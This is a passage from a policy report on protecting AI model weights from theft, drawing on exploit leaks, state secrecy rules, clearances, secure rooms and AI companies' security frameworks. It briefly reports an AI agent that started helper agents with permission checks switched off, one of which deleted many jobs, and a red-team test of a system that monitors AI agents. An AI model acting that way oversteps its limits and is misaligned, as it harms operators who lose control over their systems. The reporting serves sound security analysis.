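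American law exempts intelligence agencies from the baseline cybersecurity rules that bind the rest of the federal government. Congress expected the agencies to exceed them. In 2020 Senator Ron Wyden, who had obtained the task force's findings, called the exemption a mistake (Wyden's office, *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*). The baseline rules might have helped, but a network can meet its official requirements and still be highly vulnerable, as the CIA's was.

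### The general manager of Trenchant

Trenchant, part of the American defence company L3Harris, makes exploits and sells them only to the US government and a few close allies. It kept its code on an air-gapped network, meaning one not connected to the internet. Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's equivalent of the NSA, copied the code from that network onto a portable hard drive. From April 2022 he sold exploits under a false name to Operation Zero, a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government.

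According to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, Williams's first contract was for about $240,000 and a later one for $2 million, and he charged extra to keep the exploits working after the sale. In October 2024 Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had some of its code. It put Williams, whom it had just made general manager, in charge of an inquiry. The inquiry found no break-in, only a former employee who had gone online with a device that should have stayed isolated. The company also fired a man it suspected of stealing exploits, who says he was innocent. In June 2025 Williams signed another contract, for $500,000, although he knew the FBI was investigating. He confessed in August, when agents confronted him with the evidence.

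Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets and admitted taking eight exploit components. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervision afterwards, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He had to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and luxury goods. Zero Day reports that the court later ordered him to pay his former employers another $10 million, while prosecutors had wanted $35 million. On the day of the sentencing the US government also sanctioned Operation Zero. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that this was the first use of a statute against foreigners who profit from stolen trade secrets.

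Williams earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant between 2022 and 2025. Prosecutors said he wanted a bigger house and more jewels. He blamed burnout, depression and financial trouble, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. Either way, a criminal record check would have found nothing.

Exploits tend to spread beyond their first buyer. Williams kept selling them even after he discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) follows a kit of 23 iPhone exploits through three sets of users in 2025. A surveillance company's customer had it in February. By the summer, suspected Russian spies were using it against Ukrainians, and by the end of the year, criminals in China were using it to steal cryptocurrency. Google could not tell how the kit passed from one group to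 the next. Some researchers think it may have begun as an American tool, according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026), but its origin is unproven. The kit worked only on iPhone software from December 2023 or earlier, yet people were still falling victim to it two years later.

### Which flaws to keep

A government that finds a software flaw can keep it secret for spying or tell the maker, who can then protect everyone, including the government's own computers. The United States decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" are the different agencies' interests. The process was mostly secret until November 2017, when the White House published its charter. Inside Privacy attributes the publication partly to criticism over attacks that had reportedly used flaws the government kept secret.

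An agency that finds an unknown flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA, and other agencies have five working days to respond. If they cannot agree, a board with members from ten departments and agencies votes on it. The CIA and the Defense Department have seats, but so do Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. The board weighs four kinds of consideration:

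- defence, including how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, and whether users would install a patch
- the flaw's value for spying, police work and military operations
- the effect on American companies if the government's knowledge came out
- the effect on relations with other countries

Under the charter, agencies should disclose a flaw unless they can show an overriding reason to keep it, and every year the board reconsiders each flaw it has kept. The government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, according to a Zero Day headline on the first official report, but it did not publish the number it kept. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) quoted an official who said the country had "given up some really exquisite capabilities" by disclosing flaws. The official may well be right, but the number of disclosures is a poor measure of the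 policy, because keeping one flaw like EternalBlue can matter more than disclosing dozens of minor ones.

Andi Wilson of the Open Technology Institute welcomed the charter. The institute had long pressed for reform of what it called a "highly secretive process". Other objections remain. The NSA runs the secretariat and is probably the government's heaviest user of exploits. The process rests on policy, so a president can change it without Congress. Agencies can also keep flaws out of the process if they bought them under a confidentiality agreement, which gives them a reason to buy on those terms.

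Whether it is reasonable to keep a flaw secret depends a good deal on how soon someone else will find it, and researchers disagree about that. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, examined about 200 flaws from a private stockpile and estimated that outsiders found 5.7 per cent of them within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied a larger set of flaws that were already public and estimated 15 to 20 per cent. If these rates held for five years, about as long as the NSA used EternalBlue, an outsider would have a 25 per cent chance of finding a given flaw on the first estimate and at least a 56 per cent chance on the second. Both estimates predate AI models that are good at finding flaws, so the true rate is probably higher now. Neither includes the chance that someone steals the exploit, as happened with EternalBlue.

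### Export controls on intrusion software

Governments have also tried to restrict trade in these tools. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate export controls, added systems for creating and running "intrusion software" to its control list. The main aim was to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments, but the wording also covered the technical knowledge needed to develop intrusion software.

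When the US Commerce Department proposed its own version of the rules in 2015, security researchers objected that they might need a licence to explain a flaw to a foreign colleague or report it to a foreign software maker. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal uncertainty. The department dropped its draft, and in 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted people who report flaws or respond to attacks. The American rules took effect only in 2022, with a further exception for most legitimate security work. Anyone drafting export rules for model weights could save several years by writing the exemptions for defenders first.

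### Stolen exploits and stolen weights

The owner of a stolen exploit can make it less useful by reporting the flaw it relies on to the software's maker. After the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw behind EternalBlue, Microsoft released a patch that made the exploit useless against updated computers, even though the thieves still had their copy. An AI developer has no similar remedy for a stolen model, which loses value only as better models become available.

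A developer could still protect the likely targets. The CIA task force criticised the agency for building its tools without preparing "mitigation packages" in case they leaked, and AI companies could prepare such packages for each major model. If tests show that a model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can use it to find and fix as many as possible before a thief finds them, and decide in advance whom to warn after a theft. This would reduce the harm but not remove it, as WannaCry's victims had not installed a patch that had been available for two months.

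The equities process transfers less well to model weights. It favors disclosure because a flaw that is made public can be fixed, whereas publishing a model's weights would only spread them further. The process could help decide what to do with flaws that AI models find, but it binds only federal agencies, so a company whose model finds a flaw decides for itself what to do with it.

None of the three owners is known to have caught the theft as it happened. The CIA learned of its loss from WikiLeaks, and Trenchant found out two and a half years after Williams's first sale. The NSA may have known before the Shadow Brokers appeared, but has never said so. This record makes the lack of any confirmed theft of frontier weights even less reassuring.

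The Trenchant case also gives a rough idea of how much a buyer will pay an insider. Operation Zero promised Williams a total of about $4 million, which is within the $10 million budget that RAND assumes for a routine operation by a leading state. A frontier developer's weights are worth far more than eight exploit components, so a buyer could offer an engineer far more for them. Williams's case suggests that high salaries offer little protection. An AI company that suspects a theft should bring in investigators who have no access to the weights and do not report to anyone who has.

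The CIA lost its tools after neglecting measures that it already used on its own office network, most of them cheap, so its loss doesn't show that digital secrets are impossible to keep. Two-person control over administrator rights would probably have stopped Schulte, who was working alone. Trenchant had air-gapped a network but apparently let its staff attach portable drives to it. The public also hears only about the secrets that get out, and the agencies that lost tools presumably hold many other exploits that no one has stolen.

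The reasons for the neglect are less encouraging for AI companies. The CIA's developers were in a hurry, had important work to do and liked to share it freely, and all of that is at least as true of a frontier AI developer trying to stay ahead of its rivals. The missing measures would also have been aimed at two employees acting alone, so these losses provide little evidence about whether any set of measures could protect weights from a foreign intelligence service that made stealing them a top priority.

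## State secrets: clearances, compartments and secure rooms

Hacking tools are a small part of what the US government keeps secret. It also protects war plans, satellite designs, diplomatic cables and the names of spies, under one general set of rules on who may see a secret, where they may read it and which computers may hold it. A thief can copy most of these secrets as easily as a model's weights, and the owner may never notice. The biggest difference is that several million Americans hold security clearances, whereas a frontier developer could probably manage with a few dozen people who can read its weights directly.

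### Levels and compartments

An executive order that President Obama signed in 2009 set three levels of secrecy. Officials mark information Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be "exceptionally grave". Higher levels require stricter vetting, stronger safes and separate computer networks. (Nuclear weapon data has its own rules under the Atomic Energy Act.)

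To read a secret, a person needs both a clearance at its level and a need to know, meaning that their job requires that particular information. For the most sensitive intelligence, governments enforce this with compartments, each with its own list of named people. A satellite engineer with a Top Secret clearance, for example, can't look up the name of a spy in Moscow.

Compartments limit how much one traitor can give away, but they help less if the traitor's job requires access to many of them. Aldrich Ames's job at the CIA was to protect its operations against the Soviet Union, so he needed to know who the CIA's Soviet agents were. He began selling their names in 1985, and the Soviet Union executed at least ten people. Ames passed two lie-detector tests before the FBI arrested him in 1994.

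Compartments also keep honest people from connecting facts. After the attacks of September 2001, a national commission criticised American agencies for sharing too little, and the agencies gave more people access to their networks. Chelsea Manning, a junior army analyst in Iraq, used that access in 2010 to copy about 750,000 documents for WikiLeaks.

### Vetting people, then watching them

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95 per cent of the federal government's background investigations. An applicant fills in a long form about past addresses, debts, drug use and foreign contacts. Investigators check it against official records and, for higher levels, interview people who know the applicant. An adjudicator then decides whether to grant the clearance. In September 2026 ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported the average times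 for contractors' staff:

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Decision | 126 days | 117 days |
| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

Official figures have often looked better than this because they left out the slowest tenth of cases. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives 60 days for a Top Secret investigation with those cases excluded. If contractors' cases resembled everyone else's, the slowest tenth would have to average about 430 days for both figures to be correct. That group probably includes many applicants with foreign relatives or long periods abroad, which matters for AI companies.

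It is hard to tell whether the process is getting faster. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) checked 305 official statistics on clearances and found 63 per cent of them inaccurate or incomplete (*Personnel Security Clearances*, 2025). Much of the data that Congress and the public received for 2020 to 2024 made the process look faster than it was. The wait for clearances does hold up agencies' hiring. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a queue at the civilian agency that defends federal networks.

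The director of the Pentagon's clearance appeals office said that 98 per cent of applications and reinvestigations end favourably, according to the *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) from ISOO, the office that oversees classification. Vetting may still help by deterring people with obvious problems from applying. But Ames, Manning and Joshua Schulte, who stole the CIA's hacking tools, all had clearances.

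US agencies used to reinvestigate people every five or ten years, so someone could fall into debt or change sides years before the next check. Agencies have now largely replaced this with continuous vetting. Computers regularly check arrest, financial and other records and alert security staff. ClearanceJobs reports that about 984,000 contractor employees are enrolled with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), around a quarter of its total. That implies DCSA has enrolled about 3.9 million people, not counting those whom other agencies monitor separately.

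Someone still has to investigate the alerts, and the backlog of alerts awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. Contractors complain that they cannot reliably predict how long an open case will take, and that some people with open cases are still working in trusted positions.

### Secure rooms and stray signals

People read the most sensitive intelligence in a SCIF, a sensitive compartmented information facility. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes thick concrete walls and armed guards, and some SCIFs are like that. Many others are ordinary offices whose builders followed unusually strict rules:

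- Walls run from the true floor to the true ceiling and muffle speech.
- Steel bars block any air duct with an opening larger than 96 square inches (about 620 square centimetres).
- An alarm covers the room when it is empty, and guards must usually arrive within 15 minutes, or 5 in some cases.
- Phones, cameras and fitness trackers stay outside.

The rules also cover who builds the room and where the materials come from. The United States learned the need for such rules after it let Soviet workers make concrete sections for its new Moscow embassy away from the site. In 1985, American inspectors found listening devices throughout the structure. American workers eventually removed the top two floors and built four new ones with materials shipped from the United States. AI data centres have a similar problem because their chips, cables and power equipment come from suppliers all over the world.

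Equipment can leak secrets even from a well-built room. During the Second World War, engineers at Bell Labs noticed that an army encryption machine caused spikes on an instrument across the room, and that the spikes revealed the unencrypted message. To convince sceptical officers, they recorded signals from across a New York street and recovered about three quarters of the text. The American programme against such leaks, known as TEMPEST, relies on shielded equipment, metal-lined rooms, filters on power lines and distance.

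Protection of this kind is expensive and slow to approve. Contractors told the NISPPAC meeting that official approval of a secure facility takes 12 to 18 months. They also complained that a new government tool for assessing TEMPEST risk was on course to rate every case "high risk", which would force them to spend heavily on refitting buildings even where eavesdropping was unlikely.

### Keys that never leave the device

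Encryption keys are the secrets that governments and banks guard best. A typical key is 256 bits (32 bytes) long. Its owner can keep it inside a hardware security module, a sealed device that creates the key and uses it to encrypt or decrypt whatever authorised users send. The device returns only the result, so no employee ever needs to see the key. The better devices erase the key if someone tries to open the case.

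The US Navy used to distribute encryption keys on paper lists and cards, which people could photograph. John Walker, a navy communications specialist, sold keys to the Soviet Union from about 1968 until 1985 and later recruited members of his family. The Soviets may have used the keys to read a million messages.

Model weights are harder to seal away than keys because a two-terabyte model is more than 60 billion times the length of a key, and thousands of chips may need readable copies at once. The owner of a stolen key can also replace it to protect all later messages, but a thief can keep using stolen weights after the owner replaces them. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's report on securing weights, told AI Frontiers that decades of experience show a key can be used to sign or decrypt 100 million times without being exposed. No one has similar assurance about models. In 2024 researchers recovered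 one layer of some older OpenAI models by sending them queries, and OpenAI then restricted the feature they had used.

The sheer size of the weights makes them hard to steal through stray signals. Suppose a spy's antenna picks up 1,000 useful bits a second from a machine. It could capture an encryption key in about a quarter of a second, but two terabytes of weights would take about 500 years. TEMPEST protection, which guards against such leaks, is therefore most valuable around the devices that hold the keys to encrypted weights. Shielding a whole data centre would be much harder to justify, though stray signals could also reveal the model's architecture, which is small enough to leak this way.

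### Private companies that hold state secrets

Private companies do much of the US government's secret work under the National Industrial Security Program, which dates from 1993. A company can join only if a government agency, or a contractor already in the programme, sponsors it for a contract that requires access to secrets. The company then signs a security agreement, its senior managers get clearances, and it appoints people to run security and look for insider threats. If it will keep secrets on its premises, the government must also approve its rooms and computers.

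The company must report any foreign ownership, control or influence. A small foreign shareholding may require only a board resolution that denies the shareholder access to secrets. Under a proxy agreement, the strictest common arrangement, American citizens approved by the government run the company and vote the foreign owner's shares. The owner still receives the profits but has almost no say in the business. Contractors told the NISPPAC meeting that one question on the disclosure form, about any agreement with a foreign person, is so broad that answering it can take months.

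DCSA oversees more than 12,500 cleared facilities, and its area of responsibility covers 90 to 95 per cent of classified contracts, according to GAO. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that DCSA had about 470 staff and $160 million for this work in the 2025 financial year. The staff carried out over 4,600 reviews, found more than 1,000 security weaknesses still open and recorded 815 violations. Nearly 60 per cent of the violations were "data spills", in which secrets end up on a computer not approved to hold them, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight*. DCSA does less than 40 per cent of the inspections it is supposed to do, so the true number of weaknesses is probably higher.

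The main penalty for a careless company is the loss of its clearance, which ends its access to classified contracts. This loss would ruin a company that makes only missiles but matter much less to an AI company that earns most of its money from private customers. Prosecutors can also charge individuals who mishandle secrets deliberately.

Britain uses a similar system. In 2014 it cut its classification levels from six to three (Official, Secret and Top Secret) and put most government work in the lowest. The United States still has Confidential, though a question at the NISPPAC meeting suggests that officials have considered dropping it. British companies also need approval to keep higher-level secrets on their premises. The standard check on individuals for Secret material normally requires five years' residence in Britain, and the deeper check for Top Secret requires ten. British nationality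 isn't always necessary, whereas American clearances go only to citizens, apart from rare permits that let a foreigner see specified information up to Secret.

### Snowden and Teixeira

Edward Snowden worked for a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii. In 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of secret files on electronic surveillance. A congressional committee later said he had taken about 1.5 million documents, a figure he disputes, and the NSA had trouble establishing what he had taken. The Hawaii site reportedly lacked monitoring software that the agency had already installed elsewhere.

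Snowden's vetting had also been weak. USIS, a private company, did a background check on him in 2011. The Justice Department later accused the company of passing on at least 665,000 checks without the quality review it had promised. A better check might still have cleared Snowden, who had no criminal record and said he acted from principle.

The NSA responded with two-person control over sensitive data and high-risk tasks, closer monitoring for odd behaviour, and independent audits. Anne Neuberger, its chief risk officer at the time, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to accept that "trusted insiders could pose real threats". The NSA also said it would cut its system administrators by 90 per cent. In 2016, however, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had only partly introduced the two-person controls and had not effectively reduced the number of people with special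 access. Harold Martin's hoard of NSA files was also discovered that year.

Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computers at an intelligence unit. He had a Top Secret clearance so that he could work on the network, but it also let him read far more than his job required. From 2022 he shared secrets with friends in an online chat group, first typing them out and later photographing printed pages. The secrets, some of them about the war in Ukraine, spread across the internet in April 2023, and he was later sentenced to 15 years in prison.

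Colleagues had caught Teixeira taking notes on intelligence and searching for material he didn't need. Supervisors told him to stop, but they didn't report everything they knew to security officials. Air Force investigators concluded that a full report would probably have led to him losing access. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

A thief could not steal a frontier model the way Teixeira stole documents, because two terabytes of weights printed in ordinary type would fill more than a billion pages. The threat to an AI company is much closer to Snowden's method of copying files in bulk with an administrator's permissions. In both the Teixeira and Snowden cases, the government had the right rule but didn't enforce it on the people who maintained its computers.

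### The cost of keeping too much secret

The US Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) estimated that the classification system cost about $18 billion in 2017. Much of that money protects information that doesn't need protecting. Thomas Kean, who led the commission on the September 2001 attacks, said that three quarters of the classified material he read should not have been classified. Officials have little reason to classify less, because they can get into serious trouble for releasing a secret but hardly ever for marking a harmless document Secret.

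Excessive secrecy also makes it harder to hold officials to account. In 1948 an American bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report on grounds of national security, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The families saw the report about half a century later and found that it described poor maintenance and contained almost nothing about the secret equipment.

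In a more recent case, the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, told a Senate hearing in March 2013 that the NSA did not "wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Snowden's files showed that it was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. In 2015 an appeals court held that the law did not authorise this bulk collection, and Congress ended it that year. Secrecy had kept most of the public and many members of Congress from learning of the programme and objecting earlier.

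An AI company could similarly invoke national security to hide a failed safety test or an accident. A secrecy rule should therefore cover the weights, and perhaps some details of how the company protects them, but leave test results and incident reports open.

### What Mythos did to classified networks

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that an AI model had taken hours, not weeks, to break into "almost all of our classified systems". He said General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, had told him this, and he used it to argue that companies should have to let the government test models before release. The model Warner described was Mythos, which Anthropic has kept from the public because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

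If Warner was right, moving weights onto classified networks would give much less protection than people assume. But other accounts are more modest. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities within hours during a test with intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them that quickly (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (The Next Web, 2026) stresses that agencies were testing their own defences and that no one has claimed a real breach.

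Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, whose article spread Warner's remark, wrote that it would be a mistake to read it literally. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that he thought the result surely depended on using Mythos alongside other tools "under very particular conditions". More than 100 cybersecurity experts told the government in a letter that Mythos was good at such work but not uniquely so. Britain's AI Security Institute, however, rated it substantially more capable at attacks than any model it had tested before.

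As of early December 2026, neither the NSA nor Anthropic has published the results, so the public doesn't know how many systems were involved or what access the testers started with. If they started with an account on a classified network, the test would be weak evidence of whether an outsider could get through an air gap. It would be better evidence of the threat from an insider like Snowden, who could now have an expert hacker's help.

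Classified networks also share some weaknesses with ordinary networks. In November 2026 one of the NSA's classified networks had an outage that the director of national intelligence linked to work on fixing PHP, common software for running websites, according to DiMolfetta's *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (2026). A model that can find flaws in public software can therefore find some that also affect secret networks. Older and custom-built systems are a particular worry because they are hard to modernise. IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) recommends dividing such networks into isolated sections and improving detection while owners plan replacements.

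### Clearances and secure rooms for AI companies

Secure rooms suit the few people who need to read a model's weights directly. Nevo told AI Frontiers that most work at AI companies doesn't require this, and that even SL5, RAND's highest level, would not put the whole organisation in a SCIF. A developer could build a few rooms without phones or portable drives, allow access to readable weights only from there, and require a second person's approval for each session. The room's computers would also need egress limits. (The machines that run the model for customers are a separate problem, which a draft standard tries to solve by adapting SCIF rules to data centres.)

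Long approval times are a serious obstacle. If a developer waited 12 to 18 months for each new facility, open models could catch up with its own before the facility was ready. The developer would have to build secure space in advance and reuse it for successive models. Congress has set up a pilot scheme that lets small contractors and universities use a provider's approved classified systems instead of building their own. A similar scheme could help smaller AI developers, though a provider that held several companies' weights would be an attractive target.

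Inspection should be easier for AI than for defence contractors because there are so few frontier developers. An agency could inspect all of them several times a year with a small fraction of DCSA's staff, if it could hire people who understand AI systems. The foreign ownership rules would need adjusting, since AI companies have investors and customers worldwide, and funds from Gulf states have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Limiting the rules to owners who could influence security or demand access to the weights would address the real risk with less paperwork.

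Putting the weights in their own compartment would disrupt little work, because the person who maintains a weight store does not need to know the training methods and most researchers do not need to enter the store. Splitting up the research would be more disruptive, because people would repeat each other's mistakes and safety staff might miss a problem that spans two teams.

Vetting fits AI companies worst because so many of their researchers come from abroad. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of the world's top AI researchers are originally from China. The estimate comes from MacroPolo, a research group that counted where researchers with papers at a leading 2022 conference took their first degrees. The figure is old, covers researchers worldwide, and doesn't measure citizenship, since many of those who moved to America may have become citizens. Frontier developers don't generally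 publish their staff's nationalities, so there is no good current figure for how many people a clearance rule would exclude.

In June 2026 the US government briefly imposed a broad nationality rule on Anthropic. It ordered the company to keep foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more limited model for the public. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. A rule that covered only direct access to the weights would affect far fewer people. But requiring American clearances for that access would still exclude some of the engineers who know the systems best, and engineers with relatives in China could wait well over the average eight months for a clearance. Britain's emphasis on residence would exclude fewer people, but investigators would have less information about someone who grew up in a country that won't cooperate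 with them. The choice between the two approaches matters less when fewer people need direct access to the weights.

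## How AI companies guard weights today and what the law requires

No American law requires an AI company to keep its weights in a secure room or vet the engineers who can read them. Each company decides how much security to adopt and how much of it to disclose. Most large developers have published safety frameworks that include promises about weights, and since 2025 a few laws have begun to make those promises legally binding.

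### What the companies promise

Twelve companies published frameworks of this kind after an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. They revise them often (Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026), so the dates matter:

| Company | Date of promise | Attackers or level it names | Access to weights and limits on copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July and August 2026 | Criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies | Two people must approve access; egress limits |
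| OpenAI | April and June 2025 | No level; stricter controls for more capable models | Access only for those whose work requires it; controls on outgoing data |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | About SL2 for most dangerous capabilities, SL3 or SL4 for models that speed up or automate AI research | Little detail |
| Meta | February 2025 | No level | Core research team only, or a few experts for the most dangerous models |
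| Microsoft | February 2025 | Most cybercrime groups and insiders | Core research, safety and security staff only; probably physical bandwidth limits for the most dangerous models |
| xAI | August 2025 | Thieves other than states | Little detail |

Google DeepMind's target of RAND's SL2 is low for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because SL2 is not designed to stop insiders. Google's actual security may well be better, as it has been defending itself against state hackers since a Chinese group broke into its network in 2009. OpenAI has said it runs an insider-risk programme, and its 2025 framework calls for outside auditors to check its security regularly, though the company decides how much of their findings to publish.

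Anthropic has published the most detail, which also makes it the easiest to criticise. In May 2025 it introduced its ASL-3 protections, which are designed to stop thieves other than states. Eight days earlier, it had revised its policy so that these protections did not have to stop "sophisticated" insiders, broadly meaning people who already have access to systems that process the weights. These are the employees best placed to steal the weights. Critics have also asked whether the protections would stop corporate spies at the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models, because staff there can physically reach the machines.

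*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's own 186-page document, lists ten controls on weights. Besides egress limits and two-party approval, they include:

- a list of approved programs, with all others blocked
- hardware keys for logging in
- a fresh login every hour for anyone with a privileged cloud account
- automatic refusal of privileged commands from unapproved places

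Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which. This is reasonable, because a list of weak points would help a thief, but it means outsiders can't tell how well the controls work.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It only recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", which it thinks models will need once they can automate top research teams, and controls that would bind every insider, including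 the chief executive.

Anthropic argues that if one careful company stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. This argument has some force when applied to theft. If several companies have equally capable models, a thief will go to the one with the worst security, and one company's expensive defences will do little to protect the world. The argument is much weaker for a company with a clear lead, because its weights are the ones most worth stealing.

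Anthropic's security improvements may also lag behind advances in AI. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap says AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The company expects to have met most of its safety goals by then, but it does not aim to have broadly hardened its internal systems until July 2027, when it plans to have completed "a strong majority" of the improvements. In May 2026 it added that, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. RAND's SL5 requires such a network for stored weights. Anthropic also says it cannot guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers, which is probably true of every developer.

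### How much of this outsiders have checked

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would still score only 54 per cent. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions.

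These scores measure what companies wrote, across all kinds of catastrophic risk, and a company with excellent guards might prefer to write very little about them. The frameworks are therefore a poor guide to actual security, and people have tried to estimate it in other ways:

- In May 2025 Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk by the co-leader of a task force on SL5, put most frontier developers between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3. She thought that a few might have started on SL4 and that some were much further behind.
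- In 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the industry, put frontier companies at roughly SL3.
- In August 2026 Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet meet the standard needed to stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers with new zero-day exploits.

None of these estimates comes from a published test of a company's defences. Thiergart called hers a personal estimate. Anthropic's estimate of its own security is credible, since companies seldom exaggerate their weaknesses, but Anthropic cannot see much of its rivals' security. SL3 may also be slightly generous, because RAND's definition of that level includes stopping insiders with real access, and Anthropic says its protections do not cover the most capable ones.

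Published incidents give some idea of where the gaps are. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out. They could query the model but never had its weights, so this was a lapse in customer access control, not a theft. But it came through a supplier, as many thefts of other secrets have.

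Another incident in the August report is more relevant to the risk from insiders. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start helper agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic kept no log of this employee's use of AI, and it learned of the problem only because the jobs had vanished. Someone who had only copied a file on those machines might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all staff or all use of sensitive machines.

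A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking part of this monitoring, the system that monitors Anthropic's own AI agents. The attacks exposed several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. No one has published a similar test of any company's weight store.

Companies can also keep quiet about break-ins. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI told its staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, and the press reported the break-in more than a year later. The hacker apparently never reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

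Anthropic expects protecting its weights to get harder because it is adding computing power from many providers, some with weaker security than others. It also points out that as it makes its public services harder to misuse, for instance by checking customers' identities more strictly, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

### Leaks and thefts by people with access

The LLaMA and Mistral leaks both came through outsiders whom the companies had trusted with complete weight files. In early March 2023, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download all four sizes of LLaMA, about 220 gigabytes in total. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but by then there were too many. That July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

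In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral's best model, which the company had not released. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an older model. Someone had rounded the copy's weights to make the file smaller. The copy also carried a watermark, which may have helped Mistral recognise it.

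Most frontier developers now avoid this kind of leak fairly easily by letting customers use their best models without sending them the weights. They still have to trust their own staff and the data centres they rent.

Leon Ding, an engineer at Google, committed the most serious proven theft by an AI company's employee. For about a year from May 2022, he copied text from internal documents into a note-taking app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid detection. He stole more than 2,000 pages of confidential information, according to *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, testimony to Congress by Feith, a fellow of the Hudson Institute, a think tank. Ding was secretly building a business in China at the time, and while he was abroad a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office so that he would appear to be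 at work. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

Ding took descriptions of Google's AI chips and of the software that makes thousands of them work together, but no weights. Two thousand pages of text take up a few megabytes, around a millionth of the size of a two-terabyte model, so a limit on outgoing data that would delay a weight thief for months would not have delayed him at all. Protecting know-how depends much more on noticing odd behaviour, and Ding's case gave Google a good deal of it to notice.

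Other accusations have gone only to civil courts. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred him from related work there. Such disputes are common when rivals hire each other's staff, and xAI's allegations concerned trade secrets in general, not a stolen weight file.

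### What the law requires

Three sets of rules govern, or will soon govern, how developers secure weights. Two others cover sending weights abroad, but one has been withdrawn and the other is still a draft.

| Rule | Who must do what | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
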